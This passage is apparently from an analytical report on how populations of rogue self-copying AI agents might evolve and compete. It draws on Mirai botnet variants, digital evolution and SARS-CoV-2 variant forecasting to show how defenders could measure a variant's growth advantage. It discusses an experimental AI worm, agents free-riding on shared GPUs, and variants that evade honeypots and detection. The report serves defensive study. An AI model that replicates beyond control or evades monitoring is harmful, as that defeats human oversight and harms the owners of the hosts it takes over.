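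Contributors could also recognize free-riders and refuse to help them. Suppose they catch a free-rider with probability d, and checking costs each contributor m. The free-rider's advantage is then

c + m − db(1 − x)

With m at 1% and the same b and c, contributors must catch at least 30% of free-riders to keep rare ones from spreading. If they catch 60%, rare free-riders are at a 6% disadvantage, but exclusion matters less as contributors become scarcer, and free-riders win once they exceed half the population. Exclusion therefore works only if it starts while free-riders are still a minority.

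Checking may also become rare while there are no free-riders to catch, because an agent that contributes without checking saves 1%. A shared password wouldn't exclude free-riders, since a free-riding variant inherits the password from its contributing parent. Agents would have to check what others had done.

In Tierra, free-riders evolved in response to such defenses. Some programs became immune to parasites because their code did not retain information on size and location, so parasites that ran it lost track of their own. According to Ars Electronica, the immune programs re-examined themselves before each copy, which took extra processing time, and some parasites got around the defense by doing the same. When Ray tested 15 parasites of 51 instructions against one immune host, 14 could not invade, but one coexisted with it. Other programs captured the processor time of any parasite that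 used their code, which drove the parasites extinct. Some of these programs' descendants came to depend on one another to copy themselves, and a 27-instruction cheater invaded them. *Coevolutionary dynamics of viruses and their defective interfering particles* (Muthupandiyan and Yin, 2026) models a comparable contest, in which interference depends on how similar the traits of the virus and the defective particle are.

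Clustering works without any recognition, as long as contributors mostly share with other contributors. Leeks and colleagues measure this by relatedness, r, which is 1/N when a group contains N equally common lineages. Contributors then win if

rb > c

With b at 20% and c at 5%, the condition holds only if a group contains fewer than four lineages. It also assumes that a group's extra copies can find hosts outside the group, because a lineage gains nothing by helping its group if those copies only displace one another.

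Viruses often fail to meet this kind of condition. Leeks and colleagues cite a study of influenza in guinea pigs that found 5 to 15 viral genomes per infected cell. If each came from a different lineage, relatedness (r) would be between 7% and 20%. Vaccine manufacturers sometimes restart their virus cultures from very few particles, which raises relatedness and makes it harder for defective viruses to spread. In yeast, spatial structure always helped producers, although some theory had predicted otherwise.

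A population collapse can help contributors. Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, engineered bacteria that share a compound they need to survive a lethal stress. Free-riders caused the population to crash, but the crash could rescue cooperation if spatial structure limited mixing and the compound was essential. Takedowns might have a similar effect on rogue agents. If each network regrew from a single survivor, only those founded by contributors would recover, because free-riders would have no contributors to exploit.

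### Free-riding on a worm's GPUs

The worm that Guan and colleagues built depends on sharing, because GPU hosts run the model for copies on weaker devices. A copy on a security camera runs no model because its hardware can't, so that alone doesn't make it a free-rider. If it copied itself to a GPU host, the new copy would install a model and share it.

Free-riding would require a heritable difference. For example, an edited copy might refuse outside queries whenever it ran on a GPU host, while its copies on weak devices kept using other agents' models. By refusing, the variant would gain c, the copies that a GPU host fails to make because it is answering queries. If the processor would otherwise be idle, c is close to zero.

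The advantage of free-riding would also depend on which copies use each GPU. In the worm's design, a GPU host serves copies downstream of it, many of which are probably its own descendants. A host that refused to serve them would mostly harm agents with the same edit. Refusing would be more advantageous if any copy could query any GPU.

Leeks and colleagues' test for cheating would settle the question with three comparisons. If refusing is cheating, a worm made up only of refusing agents should spread more slowly than one made up only of sharing agents. In a mixture, the refusing agents should spread faster than the sharing ones, and the sharing agents should do worse than they do on their own. Guan and colleagues did not test this. Their worm had no competing free-rider, and all its copies used a common pool of processors, so the runs don't show how many copies a GPU host would lose by helping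 others.

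## What has competition among worms and botnets shown?

The worm that Guan and colleagues built had no competitors on its network. Ordinary malware has competed for hosts for more than twenty years. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows. About a week later another worm, Welchia, began entering computers through the same flaw, deleting Blaster and installing Microsoft's patch. The patch kept Blaster from coming back, but it also shut out every other worm that needed the flaw. In early 2004 the email worm Netsky deleted two rivals, MyDoom and Bagle, and the programmers behind Netsky and Bagle traded insults in their code. Detailed counts of competing infections came later, with the Mirai botnet.

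### Mirai's growth

Mirai took over cameras, video recorders and home routers that still had factory passwords, and its operators used them to flood websites with traffic. Antonakakis, April and colleagues followed it for seven months in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), mainly by monitoring 4.7 million internet addresses. Infected devices searched for new hosts by contacting random addresses, so many of their attempts reached the monitored ones.

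On 1 August 2016 a single computer scanned the internet for about two hours. Mirai appeared about 40 minutes later, with 834 active devices in the first minute, 11,000 within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. Antonakakis and colleagues give a doubling time of about 76 minutes, compared with 37 minutes for the Code Red worm and nine for Blaster. The first 834 devices can't have come from doubling at that rate, so the operators had probably found them during the two-hour scan. Growth must also have slowed later in the day, because at that rate 11,000 devices would have become 64,500 in little more than three hours.

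The Mirai botnet held 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016. It peaked at 600,000 in late November, after a variant began using a flaw in certain home routers, and fell to about 100,000 by late February 2017. Much of the fall happened in a few networks, such as Telefónica Colombia, which lost 98.5% of its infections. This suggests that some network companies took action. The biggest changes in Mirai's size therefore came from changes in the supply of vulnerable hosts, and are weak evidence of which variant was the better competitor.

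### When anyone could start a variant

Mirai's source code appeared on a hacker forum on 30 September 2016, and other people soon launched their own versions. By October, a security chief at the network company Level 3 was describing a "turf war" over devices (IBTimes UK, *Mirai botnet hackers unleash cyber turf war, enslave Chinese firm's surveillance cameras*).

Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of Mirai control servers that shared no infrastructure with each other. To compare the groups' sizes, they counted how often customers' devices at one large American internet provider looked up each group's servers. The original botnet had the most lookups until early October, and two newer ones overtook it in the middle of the month. The ranking is rough because the United States was not among the ten worst-affected countries, while Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had over 40% of Mirai's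 infections.

Mirai was already removing competing malware, including other versions of itself, by the time its source code was released. Its operators also attacked one another directly. Of the 484 control servers that Antonakakis and colleagues observed, 47 were targets of Mirai attacks. A variant could therefore lose share because a rival had knocked out its server, even if the programs on the infected devices were identical.

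### Thirty-nine variants on the same devices

Griffioen's doctoral thesis, *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2022), includes a study of this contest in early 2018, conducted with Doerr. They ran 7,500 decoy devices for six weeks and recorded which variant each attacker was running. A weakness in Mirai's random-number generator also let them work out when each infection had started. They counted 203,920 infected devices and 39 variants.

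On average, 27,182 devices became infected each day and 26,757 became clean. Restarting a device removed the malware but usually left it as vulnerable as before, and 88.5% of new infections were on previously infected devices. Routers stayed infected for only 12 hours on average. The environment was nearly full and had rapid turnover, as in the earlier example where type B displaced type A.

Griffioen and Doerr estimated that each infection led to 1.0033 new ones, barely enough to maintain the population. Even this rate depended on the operators, because in most variants infected devices only looked for victims and reported them to a central server, which installed the malware. Griffioen concludes that the botnets would have died out if these servers had not kept reinfecting devices. Rogue agents, by contrast, would have to form a self-sustaining population.

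No variant took over. The next table shows how many devices ran each of four variants at some point in the study, and how many of those ran a rival at the same time. Some devices ran different variants at different times, so they count towards more than one.

| Variant | Devices | Share of all infected devices | Devices shared with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIORI | 75,249 | 37% | 5,680 |
| JOSHO | 23,487 | 12% | 3,726 |
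| MASUTA | 5,338 | 3% | 0 |
| SORA | 4,631 | 2% | 0 |

The original name, MIRAI, was second, with 31%. The botnets also succeeded in different places. AKUMA was concentrated in Japan, because its password list included one for a mobile router popular there, and MASUTA was concentrated in Vietnam. So a variant with a small share of the world's devices could do well on devices that its rivals couldn't enter.

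### One growth advantage, measured over a day

MASUTA owed its position in Vietnam to one new entry in its password list, the factory setting of an old video recorder. No other variant tried that password. In a single day MASUTA grew from 810 devices to 3,455. Its growth rate was

ln(3,455/810) = 1.45 per day

The infected population as a whole was hardly growing, so MASUTA's advantage over the rest was also about 1.45 per day, enough to double its numbers every 11 or 12 hours. If a copying generation lasted 12 hours, the average length of a router infection, MASUTA roughly doubled relative to its rivals each generation. That makes s about 1, twenty times the 5% in most of the earlier examples.

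MASUTA didn't keep growing at this rate. If it had, it would have had 200,000 devices less than three days later, but only 5,338 devices ran it at any time in the study. The new password probably gave it access to a limited number of additional devices, and the advantage disappeared once it had infected them. An estimate from one exceptional day is also much closer to a maximum than to a typical value. And we can't tell how much of the jump came from infected devices finding others and how much from a push by the operators, which Griffioen gives as one cause of such sudden jumps.

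### Which traits won?

The table suggests that evicting rivals, the most conspicuous trait of these botnets, mattered little for their overall size. MASUTA and SORA locked out all rivals but stayed small, while the largest variant, MIORI, had rivals on 8% of its devices. Only 8.9% of all infected devices ever ran more than one variant at once, so better eviction could have gained a variant few extra devices.

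The evidence for faster searching is somewhat better. Variants whose devices attacked more often tended to hold their numbers better, although the comparison covers at most 39 variants. Larger botnets also reached newly cleaned devices sooner. Griffioen says size explains half of the difference between variants in how soon they did so, but the correlation is −0.50, so size accounts for only a quarter of the variation. This effect of size does not count towards s, because a botnet with twice as many devices makes twice as many attempts, and the replicator equation already allows for that by making growth proportional to numbers.

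None of the Mirai variants could survive a restart, so the study can't show how much that ability would have helped them. The variants did differ in how soon they came back. When the same malware reinfected a device, it took 1.5 hours on average, compared with 33 hours for reinfections in general. The central servers received the passwords that had worked, so operators could return to a device without finding it again. A variant's ability to keep its devices therefore depended partly on records kept on the servers rather than on the infected devices.

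Variants also differed in how long they lasted before a restart. In one network, MIORI's infections averaged 106 minutes and MASUTA's 32. Griffioen suspects that the malware was crashing some devices. Hajime, a rival whose devices communicate with one another rather than relying on a central server, had the longest-lasting infections there, at nine times the network's average. But Hajime was not among the ten most common variants, the smallest of which ran on 2,201 devices. Griffioen and Doerr may have missed many of its infections, because they identified malware by a pattern that Mirai's code leaves in its traffic. If the count is roughly right, surviving longer on some hosts was not enough to make Hajime one of the most common variants overall.

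Botnet operators copied passwords that their competitors had introduced, and operators of small botnets mostly copied from large ones. This is horizontal transfer carried out by people, and it would reduce a variant's advantage as its rivals caught up.

The operators' role is the hardest to separate from the other factors. Among the botnets that Antonakakis and colleagues compared, one kept adding passwords but ranked only 19th of 33 in server lookups, while the botnet that ranked first had not changed in the samples they collected. Its operators may have had better servers or put in more effort, but neither study measured this. Overall, the evidence suggests that success depended more on reaching devices that rivals couldn't, and on the operators' servers, than on winning fights over a single device.

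### Routers and TV boxes in 2025 and 2026

Mirai variants are still multiplying. ThaiCERT's *Hundreds of Mirai Variants Drive 24% Surge in Botnet Activity* (2026) counts more than 116 of them and over 21,000 distinct samples. New botnets have also quickly overtaken the largest ones. According to Nokia Deepfield (2026), which monitors attack traffic for network companies, RapperBot was the largest botnet it was tracking in early 2025, with 30,000 to 50,000 devices. By the middle of the year, Aisuru had 300,000 to 500,000, including some it absorbed from RapperBot after police took that botnet down. Kimwolf followed late in the year and soon passed 2 million.

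Kimwolf probably didn't displace Aisuru, although this looks like three rapid sweeps. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes them as separate codebases run by the same operators. The operators began with Aisuru on internet-connected Linux devices in August 2024 and moved to Android TV boxes around August 2025. Those boxes usually sit behind a home router, where older botnets could not easily reach them. Nokia Deepfield estimates that 100 to 200 million devices of this newer kind are open to infection. The older botnets had about a million active devices at their peak.

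Kimwolf therefore grew mainly by infecting free hosts, much as MASUTA did on a smaller scale. In June 2026 Nokia Deepfield reported that the total number of devices active in attack botnets each day had also risen, from 1 million to 8 million in 12 months, so a botnet could have doubled in size over that time and still lost most of its share.

Botnets compete for devices when their targets overlap. Nokia says five recent botnets, including Aisuru, Kimwolf and JackSkid, target different types of device. But Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) reports that JackSkid, like Kimwolf, also sought out devices inside home and office networks. An analysis by Nokia Deepfield and Comcast found that JackSkid removes six rivals by name, along with its own older versions. Its developers later added a way to detect competitors not on that list, which the analysis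 interprets as a sign of an arms race. None of these reports gives daily counts of rival infections on the same kind of device, so we can't tell from them how much JackSkid gains from eviction.

A botnet can also be large without spreading at all. One manufacturer built a botnet into its TV boxes, so the botnet's size reflected sales and doesn't show that it copied itself well.

### Does it matter that people wrote the variants?

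The main objection to using this record is that people designed the variants, and botnets have little or no random mutation. Unit 42 reports, for example, that Kimwolf's developers added one function in direct response to losing command-and-control servers in December 2025.

This makes no difference to much of the theory, because the replicator equation uses only the growth rates of the competing types, wherever they came from. The botnet record supports the claim that a better-placed variant can overtake an established one within weeks. It also supports competitive exclusion on a single device, since more than nine in ten infected devices ran only one variant at a time. And it shows how turnover keeps variants competing in a population whose total size barely changes. It offers less support for complete sweeps. Sixteen months after the release of Mirai's code, the most common variant had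 reached little more than a third of infected devices, probably because different variants suited different hosts and new ones kept arriving.

An upgrade by a botnet's operators can also look like a selective sweep. When JackSkid's operators replace an old version with a new one, the new version's share rises steeply even if it is no better at spreading. In the earlier equation with founders, the upgrade belongs in the term u(1 − p), which counts residents that change type, not in the selection term. Researchers who saw only the shares could easily mistake the upgrade for a very large s.

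Botnets can't test the theory of mutation supply, in which the number of new variants, NU, rises with the number of agents. The burst of Mirai variants came from the publication of the code, which let more people write them. Many of those people changed very little. Of the devices that still used the name MIRAI in 2018, 93% also used the original list of addresses to avoid. An extra infected camera would not have added to the supply of variants the way an extra self-editing agent could by looking for improvements.

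Botnets also cannot be used to study error thresholds, because most infected devices receive their program from a central server, so damage to the program on one device does not pass to the next. They provide little evidence about the early generations in which most new variants disappear by chance, because an operator can start with hundreds of devices. If each of Mirai's first 834 devices had founded an independent line with only a 1% chance of lasting, the chance of losing every line would have been about 1 in 4,000.

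## How could a variant's growth advantage be measured?

MASUTA's growth rate of 1.45 a day came from two counts taken a day apart. Epidemiologists had far better data on SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, because laboratories sequenced millions of samples. Their methods require only each variant's share of the samples over time, so the same methods would work for AI agents if researchers could sample the agents well enough.

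### From shares to a growth rate

Since a constant advantage makes the log odds of a variant's share rise in a straight line, researchers plot the log odds against time and fit a line. Its slope is the difference in growth rate between the variant and its competitors. Suppose a variant rises from 5% to 50% of samples in 28 days. Its log odds go from −2.94 to 0, so

slope = 2.94/28 = 0.105 per day

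The advantage per generation also depends on the length of a generation, T. If every generation lasts exactly five days, the variant leaves e^(0.105 × 5) = 1.69 times as many copies as its competitors, so s is 0.69. The same samples would give a ratio of 1.37 with three-day generations and 2.86 with ten-day generations. A wrong value of T doesn't affect a forecast in days, which depends only on the slope.

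A variant's advantage per generation also depends on how much generation length varies. If agents copy and disappear at constant rates, some generations are much shorter than the average. Suppose the residents' numbers are steady, their generations average five days, and the variant copies faster but disappears at the same rate. Its advantage per generation is then 1 + 0.105 × 5 = 1.53, compared with 1.69 if every generation lasted exactly five days.

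With several variants, a plot of one against all the rest can mislead, because the rest keep changing. Multinomial logistic regression instead compares each variant i with one reference type, 0:

ln(pᵢ/p₀) = aᵢ + bᵢt

Here aᵢ sets the variant's starting level and bᵢ is its growth advantage over the reference. The advantage of variant i over variant j is bᵢ − bⱼ. A variant that outgrows the reference by 3% a day will lose share once a third type with an 8% advantage becomes common, but its bᵢ will stay at 3%.

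### The Alpha variant

Alpha, also called B.1.1.7, first appeared in southeast England in September 2020. Davies, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Estimated transmissibility and impact of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 in England*, applied multinomial regression to a British collection of more than 150,000 sequenced samples. They found that Alpha's growth rate exceeded that of B.1.177, the previously dominant lineage, by 0.104 a day (95% confidence interval 0.100 to 0.108). If a generation of infection lasts 5.5 days, each person with Alpha infected 77% more people than each person with B.1.177 did. If it lasts 3.6 days, which they also considered, the figure would be about 45%.

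Estimates also varied by method and country. Hinch, Panovska-Griffiths and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 variant fitness and the impact of interventions in England*, simulated the spread of variants between 149 areas. *Introduction and transmission of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7, Alpha variant, in Denmark* used sequences from 34% of the country's positive cases. *Changes in symptomatology, reinfection, and transmissibility associated with the SARS-CoV-2 variant B.1.1.7* reports its own estimate and cites Volz and colleagues, who put the increase at 50–100%.

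| Estimate for Alpha | Increase in infections per infected person | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Davies and colleagues, UK sequences | 77% | 73–81% |
| Davies and colleagues, local reproduction numbers in England | 43% | 38–48% |
| Davies and colleagues, transmission model of England | 82% | 43–130% |
| Hinch and colleagues, England | 71% | 65–77% |
| *Introduction and transmission of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7*, Denmark | 58% | 56–60% |
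| *Changes in symptomatology*, UK | 35% | 2–69% |

All of these studies found an advantage, but several of the intervals don't overlap. Each interval is calculated as if its model were right, so it leaves out much of the uncertainty. The studies also compare Alpha with different competitors. Hinch and colleagues' 71% is Alpha's advantage over lineages older than B.1.177. They estimate that B.1.177 had a 14% advantage over those same lineages, so Alpha's advantage over B.1.177 would be about 50% (1.71/1.14).

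Davies and colleagues point out that if people with Alpha were more likely to get tested, Alpha's share would look too high, but the bias would multiply its odds by the same factor every week. That would raise the whole log-odds line without changing its slope, which measures the growth advantage.

But the slope doesn't show why a variant is growing faster. Davies and colleagues compared five explanations, including a shorter generation time. Suppose two types infect the same number of people per case, but one has four-day generations and the other has five-day generations. If each case leads to 1.5 new ones, the faster type gains 2.0% a day on the slower. If each case leads to only 0.8, the faster type loses 1.1% a day, because it shrinks by the same fraction every four days instead of every five. A shorter generation time would therefore have made Alpha lose share during the strict controls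 of late December 2020, which didn't happen. Greater transmissibility fitted the data best, and a longer infectious period also fitted well. Defenders could apply the same test to rogue agents by watching which variants lose share when the population shrinks.

### Learning from millions of genomes

Obermeyer, Jankowiak and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of 6.4 million SARS-CoV-2 genomes identifies mutations associated with fitness*, extended the regression to 3,000 groups of related viruses in 1,560 regions. In their model, a lineage's growth rate is the sum of its mutations' effects, so every lineage that carries a mutation helps to estimate that mutation's effect. The top-ranked mutation had arisen in 33 lineages and raised fitness by an estimated 5.1% per 5.5-day generation. By mid-December 2021, the model could identify the BA.2 lineage's high fitness from only 76 sequences.

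The model estimated BA.2's fitness at 8.9 times that of the original virus (95% interval 8.6 to 9.2). The two lineages were common nearly two years apart, so this estimate depends on a chain of comparisons through the lineages in between. It also probably wouldn't hold in a population without immunity, since Obermeyer and colleagues attribute most of the recent gains in fitness to mutations that helped the virus evade immunity.

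If the same edit arose independently in many lineages of agents, defenders could pool the evidence in the same way. But a useless edit that usually occurs alongside a useful one would also appear beneficial. Obermeyer and colleagues give the same warning about mutations and recommend testing the leading candidates in the laboratory.

### How long a measured advantage stays useful

Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford (2024), in *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency*, reconstructed the data available twice a month during 2022 in eight countries and used it to forecast each variant's share 30 days ahead. For the United States and the United Kingdom, multinomial regression had a median error of 0.7 percentage points but an average error of about 6, because most forecasts were nearly right and a few were badly wrong. Assuming that recent shares would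 persist gave average errors of 13 to 14 points.

New variants were the hardest to forecast because estimates of their growth advantage changed sharply during the first one to three weeks. Collecting about 200 sequences a week removed most of the avoidable error, and 1,000 a week was sufficient.

Forecasting in real time has been harder. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) compared weekly estimates submitted from different models between October 2024 and June 2025. The baseline was a regression that pooled all American sequences and gave every state the same estimate. Outside California, no model clearly beat it, probably because most states had too few sequences to reveal local differences. California supplied 9,220 sequences, while Idaho, Maine and Nebraska supplied one each.

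Reporting delays also distorted recent trends. On 19 February 2025, the available data outside California showed one variant jumping from below 25% to 50% in a week. After the missing sequences arrived, the data showed a much more gradual rise. One California model excluded sequences reported in the previous 30 days to avoid this problem. Investigators who need weeks to analyze seized computers would face the same choice between recent data and complete data.

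Even a perfect estimate can go out of date. *Frequency dynamics predict viral fitness, antigenic relationships and epidemic growth* represents a variant's advantage as a weighted sum over groups of people with different immunity, so the advantage changes as those groups grow or shrink. Suppose an agent variant has a growth advantage of 25% per generation on hosts with a certain detection tool and none elsewhere. If 20% of hosts have the tool, the variant's overall advantage, s, is 5%. If defenders raise that share to 40%, s doubles to 10% without any change in the variant.

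### A variant that spread with tourists

B.1.177, the lineage that Alpha displaced, had spread across Europe only months earlier. Hodcroft, Zuber and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence and spread of a SARS-CoV-2 variant through Europe*, call it 20E (EU1). The first samples date from 20 June 2020, and within a month it made up about half of the sequences in Spain. By September or October it had reached 15% to 80% in many other countries. A log-odds plot would have risen steeply in one country after another.

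Hodcroft and colleagues think travel explains most of this. EU1 spread early among farm workers in northeastern Spain, then through the rest of the country, just as European borders reopened. Spain soon had far more cases than most of its neighbors, and tourists took the virus home. The researchers modeled this by letting all variants grow at the same rate within each country and adding infected travelers every week. The model reproduced the timing of EU1's rise but underestimated its final share, by a factor of up to 11 in some countries.

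A real advantage could explain that gap, but so could an underestimate of infections among travelers. German authorities reported about 2.2 times as many infections from Spain as the model predicted. In Switzerland, people infected in Spain were younger than those infected at home, and younger people tend to have more contacts. The best evidence that travel explains EU1's rise is that in most countries the rise slowed or stopped after the holidays, and EU1 did not replace the other variants. Alpha kept rising when infections were already common everywhere, so imported cases could not explain its rise.

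Hodcroft and colleagues did not rule out a slight advantage, and Hinch and colleagues later estimated one of 14% for England (95% interval 12–16%). EU1 may therefore have had a modest advantage, but much of its early rise would have happened without one.

Rogue agents arriving from elsewhere could produce the same pattern, even if their variant had no advantage. Suppose they replace 2% of the agents in a network each generation, and all of them carry the variant. Between generations 5 and 20, its share rises from 10% to 33%, which looks like an s of about 10%. Over the next 20 generations the apparent s falls to less than 5%, and if the arrivals stop, it drops to zero. To recognize this, defenders would need to know where new agents came from, or watch long enough to see the apparent s fall.

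### The smallest advantage that samples can reveal

Random error in a measured advantage comes from two sources. The sample may not match the population, and drift may have changed the population itself. For two samples of n agents each, taken t generations apart, with the variant's share near p throughout, the standard error of s is roughly

√[2/(np(1 − p)t²) + 1/(N_e p(1 − p)t)]

The first term is sampling error and the second is drift. If two samples of 200 agents are taken 20 generations apart and the variant's share is near 20%, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 0.013. If the effective population size is 1,000, drift adds an error of about 0.018. The two errors are independent, so their squares add, and the combined standard error is 0.022.

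| Agents per sample | Generations apart | N_e | Sampling error | Drift error | Smallest s that stands out from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 4.2% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.018 | 3.6% |
| 200 | 80 | 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 1.8% |
| 200 | 20 | 100,000 | 0.013 | 0.002 | 2.5% |

The last column gives the smallest estimate that would fall outside the 95% range for a variant with no advantage. Researchers would still miss a true advantage of that size about half the time. In the first row, s would have to be about 6% for them to detect it four times out of five.

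In a small population, taking ten times as many samples barely improves the estimate, because it doesn't reduce drift. Waiting longer helps more, but 20 generations could take from 18 hours to 200 days at the generation lengths considered earlier. Ordinary regression would understate the error, because it ignores drift and treats the samples as independent scatter around a fixed line.

A sample can also contain less information when its agents share an ancestor. If a single agent founds the population of each network, 200 agents from ten networks may represent only ten independent observations. The standard error from sampling then rises to about 0.056, which is larger than the 5% advantage in most of the earlier examples. Abousamra and colleagues found signs of a similar problem in the United States and the United Kingdom, where counts varied more than their models predicted.

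Choosing variants to study because they have grown can also lead researchers to overestimate their advantage. As Hodcroft and colleagues note, every large new cluster must have grown recently. If researchers measured 100 variants with no advantage, each with a standard error of 0.022, the fastest-growing one would typically appear to have an s of about 5%. They would need later samples, or samples from another population, to check whether the advantage was real.

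### What monitoring rogue agents would require

There is no known rogue population to sample, so the requirements for measuring a growth advantage have to come from experience with viruses and botnets. Defenders would first need a stable way to classify variants. Agents can share the same weights but have different prompts, or the same prompt but different tools. If agents reworded their prompts for every copy, classifying them by exact text would make nearly every agent its own variant. Virologists also have to choose how finely to classify. MacArthur and colleagues report that one naming system for SARS-CoV-2 has 58 groups and another has more than 4,700. They used the coarser one because a fine classification leaves too few samples of each type.

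However, a coarse classification can hide variants. Suppose 10% of the agents under one label have a 10% advantage and the other 90% have none. The slope for the whole label starts at about 1% per generation and rises to more than 9% after 50 generations, as the better agents take over within the label. An early estimate would be far too low. If the residents include a hidden improvement, as in Stanek and colleagues' bacteria, the slope falls instead and an early estimate is too high.

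Labels also change over time. In April 2025, virologists split one group of SARS-CoV-2 in two, which moved some viruses from the old group into a new one. MacArthur and colleagues avoided a false drop in the old group's share by classifying early and late samples with the same version of the rules. Defenders tracking AI agents could do the same only if they kept the captured prompts and code, or detailed fingerprints of them, and not just the labels.

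The next problem is getting a fair sample. Honeypots (decoy machines that defenders leave open to attack) catch the agents that attack most. Seized hosts over-represent agents that are easy to find, and a model provider's logs cover only agents that use that provider. A constant bias leaves the slope unchanged, as it did for Alpha, but a bias that changes over time distorts it. If a variant learned to avoid honeypots and was evading 63% of them after 20 generations, a true advantage of 5% per generation would look like zero.

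Uneven monitoring can make a variant appear to have a growth advantage when it has none. Suppose a variant makes up a constant 10% of agents at one cloud company and 50% at another. If the first company supplies 80% of one sample and the second supplies 80% of another taken 20 generations later, the variant's share appears to rise from 18% to 42%. Researchers would then estimate s at 6%. They can avoid this mistake by giving each source its own starting level in the regression, as Davies and colleagues did for regions, but they need enough samples from each source.

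When code can transfer between agents, the slope no longer measures s alone. In the earlier plasmid-like example, the slope would have been +4% per generation while the code was rare, even though the code's effect on copying was −5%. To separate transfer from copying, investigators would need records of which agent started which. They could then count how many carriers inherited the code and how many received it from an unrelated agent.

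The same records would also give the generation time if they included when each agent started. Short monitoring periods would still underestimate it, because a 28-day record can't include a parent that took 40 days to copy itself. Generation times may also differ between variants and lengthen as free hosts run out.

Laboratory competitions would avoid many of these sampling problems, since researchers could start two known variants on the same isolated network and record every copy. But they might leave out the conditions that give a variant its advantage. When Obermeyer and colleagues tested several high-ranking mutations in the part of the virus that attaches to human cells, the mutations did not, on average, make it better at infecting cells. Their benefit seemed to come from evading antibodies, which were absent from that test. Similarly, a competition on a network without defenders could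 miss a variant whose only advantage is escaping their notice.
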